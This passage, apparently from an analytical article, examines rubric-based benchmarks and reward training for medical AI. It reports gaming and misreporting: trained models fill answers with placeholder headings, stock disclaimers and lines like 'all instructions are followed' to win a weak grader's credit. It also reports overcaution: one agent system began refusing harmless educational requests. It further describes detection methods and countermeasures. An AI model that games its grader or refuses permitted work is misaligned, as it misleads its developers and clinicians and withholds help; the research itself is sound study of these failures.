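In the standardised scenarios, the rank correlation between raw and adjusted scores is 0.93. Kimi-K3 rises from fourth place to second, and Doubao falls from second to fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes DeepSeek-V4-Pro for fifth place, and the newer DeepSeek version overtakes GLM-5.3 for eighth. Doubao, Qwen and Kimi had nearly equal raw scores, but Doubao's answers were more than twice as long as Kimi's. Kimi would overtake Doubao even if 1,000 characters added only about 1 point, which is below all four confidence intervals.

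In the real-world scenarios, no model changes place, so the rank correlation is 1.00. The ranking still depends on the assumed effect of length. GPT-5.6 Sol finishes just behind GLM-5.3 and would pass it if 1,000 characters added about 6.9 points, a value inside both real-world intervals. OpenEvidence's first place is safer, though its lead over Baichuan-M4 shrinks from 7.3 points to 3.9. Nobody measured how length affects the scores of either of those two models, and Zhao and colleagues present the adjustment as a sensitivity analysis that does not remove the influence of length.

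### Chinese characters and Latin letters

The slope of 5.8 points per 1,000 characters is not directly comparable with HealthBench's (6.0) or HealthBench Professional's (2.9), because OpenAI's figures come from answers written mostly in Latin letters, and a Chinese character carries more content than a letter.

Liao, Fu and Hale (2015), in *How much is said in a microblog?*, compared translations of the same texts to measure how many more characters English needs than Chinese. English needed about 3.2 times as many for the subtitles of TED talks and 3.95 times as many for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, note that Mandarin generally needs fewer characters than languages in Latin script.

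At those ratios, the Chinese slope equals 1.5 to 1.8 points per 1,000 English characters, less than a third of HealthBench's and a little over half of HealthBench Professional's. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because laboratory values, units and abbreviations such as ALT are as long in Chinese as in English. The experiments also differ in their models and in how they varied length. Still, Med Evidence Bench seems to reward the same amount of extra content less than HealthBench does, even though the models tested on it miss more points and so could gain more.

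### Why careful criteria still reward length

In the open-ended scenarios of Med Evidence Bench, an answer earns positive points only by mentioning something, however carefully clinicians write the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found, in 4,000 responses from a model at eight stages of training, that length was linked to scores on this kind of criterion but not on criteria that require the absence of something.

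*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, found correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.28 between length and rubric score for two of its agents. The researchers attribute this to longer reports covering more criteria, not necessarily to graders liking verbosity.

So a positive slope does not show that the criteria failed. If the concise answer to the woman with liver disease left out the scan, it deserved to lose those 5 points, especially since the prompt asked for a complete answer. But a model told to give details may comment on every value in a laboratory report, and some of those comments will match criteria even if the model has not distinguished the results that matter from those that don't. Separate slopes for different kinds of criteria would help distinguish these cases, since a gain in recommended next steps would more likely be deserved than a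 gain in abnormal results mentioned.

Across the ten models, those that wrote more in the real-world scenarios tended to score slightly lower (rank correlation −0.32, calculated from the table), even though DeepSeek and Qwen each scored higher when told to write more. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but the contrast resembles the one in Lin's school examinations and suggests that the adjustment may lower the scores of habitually wordy models too much.

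### How well the AI grader agrees with physicians

The AI grader is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It isn't one of the ten tested models, but GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, is, and the grader could favour its answers if self-preference extends to related models. To check the grader, three senior physicians who had not worked on the rubrics graded DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers to 159 real-world scenarios, making 1,296 judgements each. The grader's macro-F1 against their majority vote was 0.930 (95% confidence interval 0.915 to 0.945). The physicians averaged 0.904 when each was compared with the other two and a fourth who settled disagreements.

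GPT-4.1 reached only 0.709 on HealthBench's consensus criteria. Part of the difference comes from using a majority vote, which is a steadier reference than a single physician. But Med Evidence Bench's physicians also agreed with each other much more than HealthBench's did, which suggests that criteria about one specific behaviour are easier to judge than criteria about appropriate hedging.

The real-world criteria fall into six groups. The table gives the ten models' average score on each and the macro-F1 of the grader and of the physicians.

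| Type of criterion | Models' average score | AI grader | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant results | 0.770 | 0.912 | 0.873 |
| Calculation | 0.392 | 0.968 | 0.962 |
| Matching evidence | 0.165 | 0.902 | 0.871 |
| Applying evidence | 0.366 | 0.848 | 0.801 |
| Recommending next steps | 0.160 | 0.873 | 0.809 |
| Avoiding critical errors | 0.955 | 0.906 | 0.930 |

Agreement was lowest on applying evidence, both for the grader and for the physicians. These criteria test whether an answer reached the right judgement about the patient, which is also where an overstated conclusion is likely to appear. The grader did worse than the physicians only on critical errors. Its published accuracy and F1 scores for these imply that, across 297 judgements, it agreed with the majority on 14 errors and disagreed on 6 judgements. Each of these few disagreements can wrongly set an answer's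 whole score to zero or wrongly spare it.

The check covered one model's ordinary answers but not the concise and detailed versions, so it cannot show whether the grader scores more leniently as answers get longer. If physicians graded the same scenarios at all three lengths, their scores would show how much of the slope comes from the grader. The team also did not validate the grader on the standardised scenarios, where the adjustment changed the ranking.

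### Right answers that name no source

To meet a criterion for matching evidence, an answer must state the relevant rule and name a source for it, usually a Chinese guideline or consensus statement. The prompts asked only for an interpretation of the case. In the liver example, the careful answer calculated the index, read it correctly and recommended the right scan, but lost 5 of 20 points because it did not say where the rule came from. An answer that cited an equivalent international guideline might have lost those points too.

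This could affect scores considerably, since 734 of the 2,277 positive criteria in the real-world scenarios (32%) belong to this group. Every model scored higher on applying evidence than on matching it, as expected if models often use a rule without naming its source. The low average of 0.165 therefore reflects both missing knowledge of the evidence and missing citations. Baichuan-M4 scored highest on matching evidence (0.344) and lowest on recommending next steps (0.082), so the weight given to attribution can also affect which model ranks first.

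Zhao and colleagues defend the requirement to name a source because it lets clinicians check the basis of a recommendation. This is a real benefit, and an answer must also state the guideline's rule to earn the points. Still, a developer could raise a model's score by training it to add citations to conclusions it already reaches, without improving those conclusions. Asking for sources in the prompt would make the test fairer. Reporting scores with and without these criteria would show how many of the points a model loses are due to missing attribution.

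## Building and training systems to satisfy the criteria

A developer who can read a benchmark's rubrics and see which criteria an answer failed can tell which sentences would earn points. The developer can then supply the missing facts by hand or train a model with the rubric score as its reward. Both methods can improve the answers, but they can also lead to rubric gaming, which means raising the score without making the answer better for its reader.

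### Facts stored for failed criteria

The company TietAI used the first method when it developed MDIA against HealthBench Professional. MDIA is a chain of AI agents that run on Google's Gemini models, which TietAI did not train further. One agent gathers information with 14 tools, such as literature searches and drug databases, and another sends the case to a specialist or generalist agent. Two more write and check the reply.

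*MDIA* describes how lost points shaped this design. An early version scored 74.3 in nephrology and 24.3 in ophthalmology. Missing specialist facts, which the developers call "anchors", accounted for 94% of the points the system failed to earn on positive criteria. The developers first assumed that an agent for each of 28 specialties would work best, but settled on three agents, for gastroenterology, ophthalmology and neurology. By their count, these specialties had the most missing anchors and offered 9.5 points of possible improvement on the whole benchmark. They then wrote specialist facts, such as the scoring systems doctors use for internal bleeding and strokes, into these agents' prompts.

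The paper attributes a 3.1-point gain over version 1.0.27 to the three branches. In its table of versions, however, the next version listed scores only 1.1 points higher with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader and 0.7 points higher with GPT-5.4.

MDIA also checks its drug advice against a short list of stored facts. Some are warnings any clinician would want, such as the danger of ACE inhibitors in pregnancy. Others look like answers to particular test questions: a certain steroid cream does not belong on the face, doctors inject the HIV drug cabotegravir every month or two, not once a year, and dental work after chemoradiotherapy can lead to bone death in the jaw. The jaw fact is also one of the paper's examples of knowledge missing from answers that scored zero.

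Knowing these facts helps a system answer clinicians who ask about the same subjects. But the benchmark score is meant to predict how MDIA would answer questions its developers have not seen, and they chose the facts after studying failures on the test itself. They scored versions on the same 525 conversations throughout, and the paper reports no score on held-out conversations. Its results therefore cannot show how much of the improvement would carry over to new questions.

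Repeated testing on the same conversations also makes it easy to mistake luck for progress. One new rule seemed to raise the score by 3.4 points on a sample of 50 conversations but lowered it by 2.5 points on all 525. The developers now require a test on all 525 before they adopt any change. This reduces the role of luck, but it also means they use the entire benchmark to choose between versions.

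The rubrics did discourage the crude shortcut of applying the drug check to every kind of task. When the developers tried this, MDIA began refusing harmless educational requests, and its score on 50 conversations fell by 13.8 points. The rubrics also influenced how firmly MDIA words its advice. The developers tried a stronger model as the final checker but rejected it because it hedged where a rubric required an explicit recommendation. That choice is right if the evidence in those cases was clear, but otherwise it makes MDIA's advice overconfident.

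### What the shorter answers lost

Answers from version 1.0.50 of MDIA averaged 4,383 characters, well above the 2,000 at which OpenAI's length adjustment starts to deduct points. For version 1.0.53, the developers set a limit of 3,000 characters and added the rule "Cut verbosity, never content". They told the agents to remove linking phrases, introductory prose and headings above single sentences, but to keep drug names and doses, score thresholds, time windows, warning signs and possible diagnoses. The average length fell to 2,789 characters.

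| Grader | Version 1.0.50 | Version 1.0.53 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.7 | 62.7 | +1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7 | 65.9 | −1.9 |

A footnote in *MDIA* describes the Gemini score as rising, but the paper's tables and discussion both show that it fell. The developers conclude that the two graders gave conflicting results on whether cutting the text helped.

The graders may not disagree, because the GPT-5.4 scores include the length adjustment. Cutting 1,594 characters reduces the deduction by about 4.7 points, but the adjusted score rose by only 1.1. The raw score must therefore have fallen by about 3.6 points, or nearer 3 if the smaller deduction did not raise the scores of answers that got zero. The paper does not state whether the Gemini scores include the adjustment. The raw score under Gemini fell by 1.9 points if they don't, and by up to 6.5 if they do. Either way, the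 shorter answers earned fewer rubric points from both graders.

The developers argue that the limit did not make answers lose any required facts (anchors), since the number of answers scoring zero fell from 83 to 80. This is weak evidence because an answer that loses one of its five required facts still scores above zero, and a smaller deduction can raise a poor answer's score above zero even if its content stays the same.

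Still, MDIA lost fewer points than OpenAI's slope predicts for a cut of this size, so its adjusted score rose. The rule may have preserved slightly more of what the rubrics reward than an ordinary request for brevity would. The 1.1-point difference is small compared with the score's standard error of about 2.3, although comparing two versions on the same conversations should be more precise than that error suggests.

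### Better writing or a closer fit to the test

The change probably made answers both more useful to clinicians and better suited to the rubrics. Most clinicians would welcome a reply without a preamble, and would especially want doses and warning signs kept. But these protected items are also the kinds of fact that rubrics commonly list. The reasons for a recommendation and the limits of the evidence are not protected, so they are among the first things cut when an answer is too long.

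For the man with chest pain, the rule would remove the opening promise of complete reliability and keep the instruction to call an ambulance. It would also keep a list of other possible diagnoses, which can earn points but won't help him in the next five minutes. Testing whether the writing is better would mean showing clinicians both versions of each reply, unlabeled, and asking which one they could act on more quickly and safely.

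Everyone who wrote *MDIA* works for TietAI, which has a commercial interest in the headline result, a lead of 3.7 points over OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians. They disclose this interest and say that the lead is within the margin of error. They also report failed versions and have published results for individual runs, without which nobody outside the company could work out that the raw score had fallen.

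### Health-SCORE: shorter answers after training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader gives each a score, called a reward, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. A rubric score can serve as the reward when a question has no single correct answer. Over many repetitions, however, the model may also learn to raise its score by exploiting flaws in the criteria or the grader.

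*Health-SCORE*, from researchers at Optum AI, tests rewards based on general criteria. The researchers grouped similar items from HealthBench's physician-written rubrics and condensed them into 29 criteria. For each conversation, an AI model selects the relevant ones, 11.5 on average. The model being trained gains one point for each positive criterion it meets and loses one for each negative criterion it meets.

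Answers became shorter under every reward for which the paper reports a length:

| Training reward | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 683 |
| Five fixed general scales | 601 |
| Physicians' rubrics | 425 |
| Health-SCORE criteria | 364 |

One of the 29 criteria is that the answer should not be long, redundant or full of unnecessary detail. When that criterion is among the 11.5 equally weighted ones selected, a wordy answer would lose about 9% of the available reward. This probably explains some of the difference between 425 and 364 tokens, but not the large drop that physicians' rubrics produced by themselves.

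The kind of task matters too. The researchers trained their model on HealthBench's health data tasks, which include writing clinical notes, where extra text is often a fault. In the paper's example, a user describes a child's ear infection and asks for a structured note. The original model added examination findings that nobody had reported, such as a bulging eardrum, and scored −0.25 on the physicians' rubric. The trained model wrote a shorter note with only the facts it had been given, and scored 0.82.

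The researchers warn, however, that even with shorter answers, a model could still take shortcuts, such as learning stock phrases, adding too many disclaimers, or concentrating on criteria that are easy for the grader to detect. One of their criteria could encourage this, since it rewards any answer that "suggests consulting healthcare provider". Telling the man with chest pain to "rest today and see your doctor tomorrow" would satisfy the wording of this criterion but would be dangerous advice. Other criteria on the list, about urgent action and harmful advice, should catch that answer, but they would not catch a needless referral at the end of a sound answer about hay fever.

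The researchers also put the selected criteria into GPT-5's prompt, without any training. Its accuracy score rose from 64.4 to 68.6, its completeness score from 57.3 to 59.3, and its context awareness score from 22.5 to 49.7. GPT-5 had the same medical knowledge in both tests, so the difference shows how much a score can depend on being told what the grader will look for. Some of this gain must be useful, because several of the criteria tell the model to point out missing information instead of guessing. But a model could get part of it with a standard request for more details.

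To guard against circular results, the researchers scored the trained models on physicians' rubrics instead of their own 29 criteria. This check was only partly independent because, although the conversations were new, the 29 criteria came from the same kind of rubrics. Models trained with Health-SCORE also did better than those trained with the simpler alternatives on a separate Chinese benchmark, which is better evidence. Regrading the GPT-5 prompting results with o3 instead of GPT-4.1 gave almost the same gains, but both graders come from OpenAI and may share biases.

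### Baichuan-M2: a length bonus with a condition

The Chinese company Baichuan ran into the opposite problem when it trained a medical model on rubrics. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) reports that the model tended to "cover everything", which made answers repetitive and slow to read. A simple reward for short answers could have pushed the model towards useless ones, so Baichuan added a bonus that an answer receives only after reaching a certain quality:

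length bonus = 4 / √L, if Q > t and the answer's rubric score is at least Q; otherwise 0

reward = rubric score + length bonus

L is the answer's length in tokens, and rubric scores run from 0 to 1. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and Q is the rubric score that about 80% of them reach. The bonus stays off until most of the group meets the fixed threshold t. The paper calls Q the 80th percentile, but its formula computes the 20th. The bonus therefore goes to roughly the top 80% of answers, not just the top 20%.

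If a model writes five answers to a question and t is 0.6, Q is about 0.66, so the bonus is available.

| Length in tokens | Rubric score | Length bonus | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 900 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| 625 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| 400 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| 25 | 0.30 | none | 0.30 |

The last answer might contain little more than "please see a doctor". Without the condition, its bonus would be 0.80 and its reward 1.10, the highest in the group. OpenAI's formula does not include this condition.

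The condition does not protect every important sentence. The 400-token answer beats the 1,600-token one even though its rubric score is 0.05 lower, and the lost points could be for a warning about kidney disease. At these two lengths, the shorter answer wins whenever its rubric score is less than 0.10 below the longer one's. The square root also penalizes added length most in answers that are already short. An extra 100 tokens lower the adjusted score by 0.021 at a length of 400 but only 0.003 at 1,600, where there is probably more to cut.

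In Baichuan's chart, answers became shorter while scores on a random part of HealthBench kept rising. The bonus evidently removed text that the rubrics did not reward. HealthBench scores don't measure whether patients or doctors would have missed any of that text.

### Points that a stricter grader rejects

Neither a higher score nor a shorter answer shows whether a model has learned to game its rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for such gaming by changing the grader. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical questions with rubrics from RubricHub. The grader during training was the fairly weak GPT-4o-mini in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another. Three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then regraded the answers with the same criteria.

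At every 25th training step, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to mark as met. They calculated the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = (points for newly credited criteria that all three models reject) / (points for all newly credited criteria)

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, 39% of newly credited points were at first for content that none of the three stronger models could find in the answer, and this rose to 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. A point counted as valid if even one of the three models approved it, so the true rates may be higher.

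The rate can rise even if the model is not learning to mislead its grader, because a steady number of grading errors makes up a larger share of new points as real improvement slows. The results on HealthBench, which the researchers did not use for training, are more convincing. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as its grader peaked at 29.3 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end, when it scored 31.6.

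Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) found the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. They also trained on RubricHub's medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on HealthBench Hard and had both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its answers. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72. If GPT-4o-mini had been too generous by a constant amount, its score would have fallen too.

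Late in training, the model's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. These can satisfy a criterion such as "well organised" whatever the answer says about the patient's illness. A developer who saw only GPT-4o-mini's scores would have thought the model was still improving.

Both experiments used small models and a cheap grader, so their numbers do not transfer to the largest commercial models. But the cost of grading is a general problem. According to Yang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, and training requires grades for thousands of answers.

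### Correct grading and worse answers

A better grader solves only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those of the original model. Three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when judging overall quality without one.

Without the rubric, the judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points, but it lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The trained model's longer answers also contained more false claims, and few of the rubrics' criteria penalised such claims.

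The weights in the rubrics fit this explanation. Criteria requiring something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight in the researchers' sample, and criteria forbidding something or checking for errors carried 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. HealthBench's weights are less one-sided, at 76.1% and 22.5%, but the preferences reversed in the same way on its questions.

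The judges were AI models, and physicians might have rated the answers differently. A judge asked to rate conciseness will mark down a model that has learned to write at length, and the length could also affect the judge's other ratings. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, because the researchers separately extracted the claims from the answers and found that the number of incorrect ones had risen.

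Mahmoud and colleagues also suggest that models can satisfy safety criteria by adding stock disclaimers, which they present as a plausible but unproven cause of higher scores. A more direct test would be to count disclaimers and referral advice before and after training, then have physicians mark which ones the patient needed.

The longer answers in this study contrast with the shorter ones in *Health-SCORE*. The tasks and rewards both differed. Health-SCORE has a criterion against wordiness and subtracts points for faults, whereas every criterion in the RubricHub data has a positive weight.

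### Penalties for known tricks

The most direct way to counter such a trick is to add a criterion against it. *AdvancedIF* (2025), which trains general models to follow detailed instructions, describes a model that began to insert sentences such as "all instructions are followed" into its answers. These sentences assured the grader that the answer was good, much as the long chest-pain answer assures the patient that he can rely on it completely. Training a special grader helped. *AdvancedIF* also added two criteria to every rubric that told the grader to look for such attempts, and reports that this solved the problem.

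Baichuan found that AI graders can misread even a clear negative criterion. When a rubric item described a fault, the grader often judged whether the answer was good or bad instead of whether the fault was present. Baichuan therefore wrote separate grading instructions for positive and negative criteria.

A physician can list the few facts that an answer needs, but not every false or irrelevant statement that could make it misleading. Mahmoud and colleagues recommend testing more negative criteria but did not test them in their own study.

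*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies reward hacking under controlled conditions by deliberately giving the grader a known bias and observing how a model learns to exploit it during training. A medical version could start with a grader that slightly favours confident wording and measure how soon the model drops its caveats.

### Hiding some of the criteria at each step

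Yang and colleagues tried a countermeasure that needs no new criteria. At each training step, they randomly removed some criteria from a question's rubric and scored all the answers to that question on the rest. A trick that satisfies a single criterion then adds nothing to the score whenever that criterion is missing.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on HealthBench Hard. The first two columns of figures are scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last column is the percentage of criteria that GPT-4o-mini marked as met and Claude rejected.

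| Training method | Best score | Average score, steps 400–600 | Wrongly credited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| About 30% removed | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 |
| About 50% removed | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
| More weight on criteria that separate the answers | 31.0 | 27.0 | 42.2 |

Removing half the criteria slowed the decline but barely changed the best score. A developer who stopped the ordinary training at its peak would have had an equally good model, but finding the peak requires a stronger grader. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones worsened the results, perhaps because these included criteria the model was learning to game. Even with the best method, GPT-4o-mini gave unearned credit on more than a third of all criteria. The researchers did only one run of each kind, and a smaller model gained nothing when they removed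 half the criteria.

The researchers offer a mathematical reason why the method might work. Suppose two answers each score 10 points above their group's average, one through a single 10-point criterion and the other through five 2-point criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being removed, both answers keep an expected lead of 5 points, but the standard deviation of that lead is 5 points for the first answer and 2.2 for the second. An answer that depends on one criterion therefore gives a less reliable training signal.

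That is useful when the single criterion rewards a neat layout, but less desirable when it is "tells him to call an ambulance now", which is worth 10 points in the chest-pain rubric. Medical rubrics often give the most points to one vital instruction, so a developer might want to exempt such criteria from removal. Yang and colleagues describe the mathematics as an intuition, not a proven explanation of their results.

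They also tried removing similarly worded criteria together, so that a near-copy of a removed criterion could not keep rewarding the same trick. This gave better results than removing criteria one at a time, in both medicine and science and for models of every size tested.

### Checks by other graders and other rubrics

Regrading answers with a stronger model exposes points that a weak grader awarded by mistake. Scoring the trained model on physicians' rubrics that were not used in training shows whether it has overfit to its training criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues used both checks successfully on the model trained with GPT-4o-mini.

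The researchers also developed a warning sign that requires no other grader. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them. In all four of the main training runs, two in medicine and two in science, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's rubric score peaked. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training.

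All these checks measure how well an answer meets a rubric, so they can miss flaws the rubric doesn't capture. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B passed the check on physicians' rubrics, since its HealthBench score was still rising when training ended. It also did well when the three leading models graded it by the criteria. Its losses in accuracy and relevance appeared only when the judges compared whole answers without the rubric.
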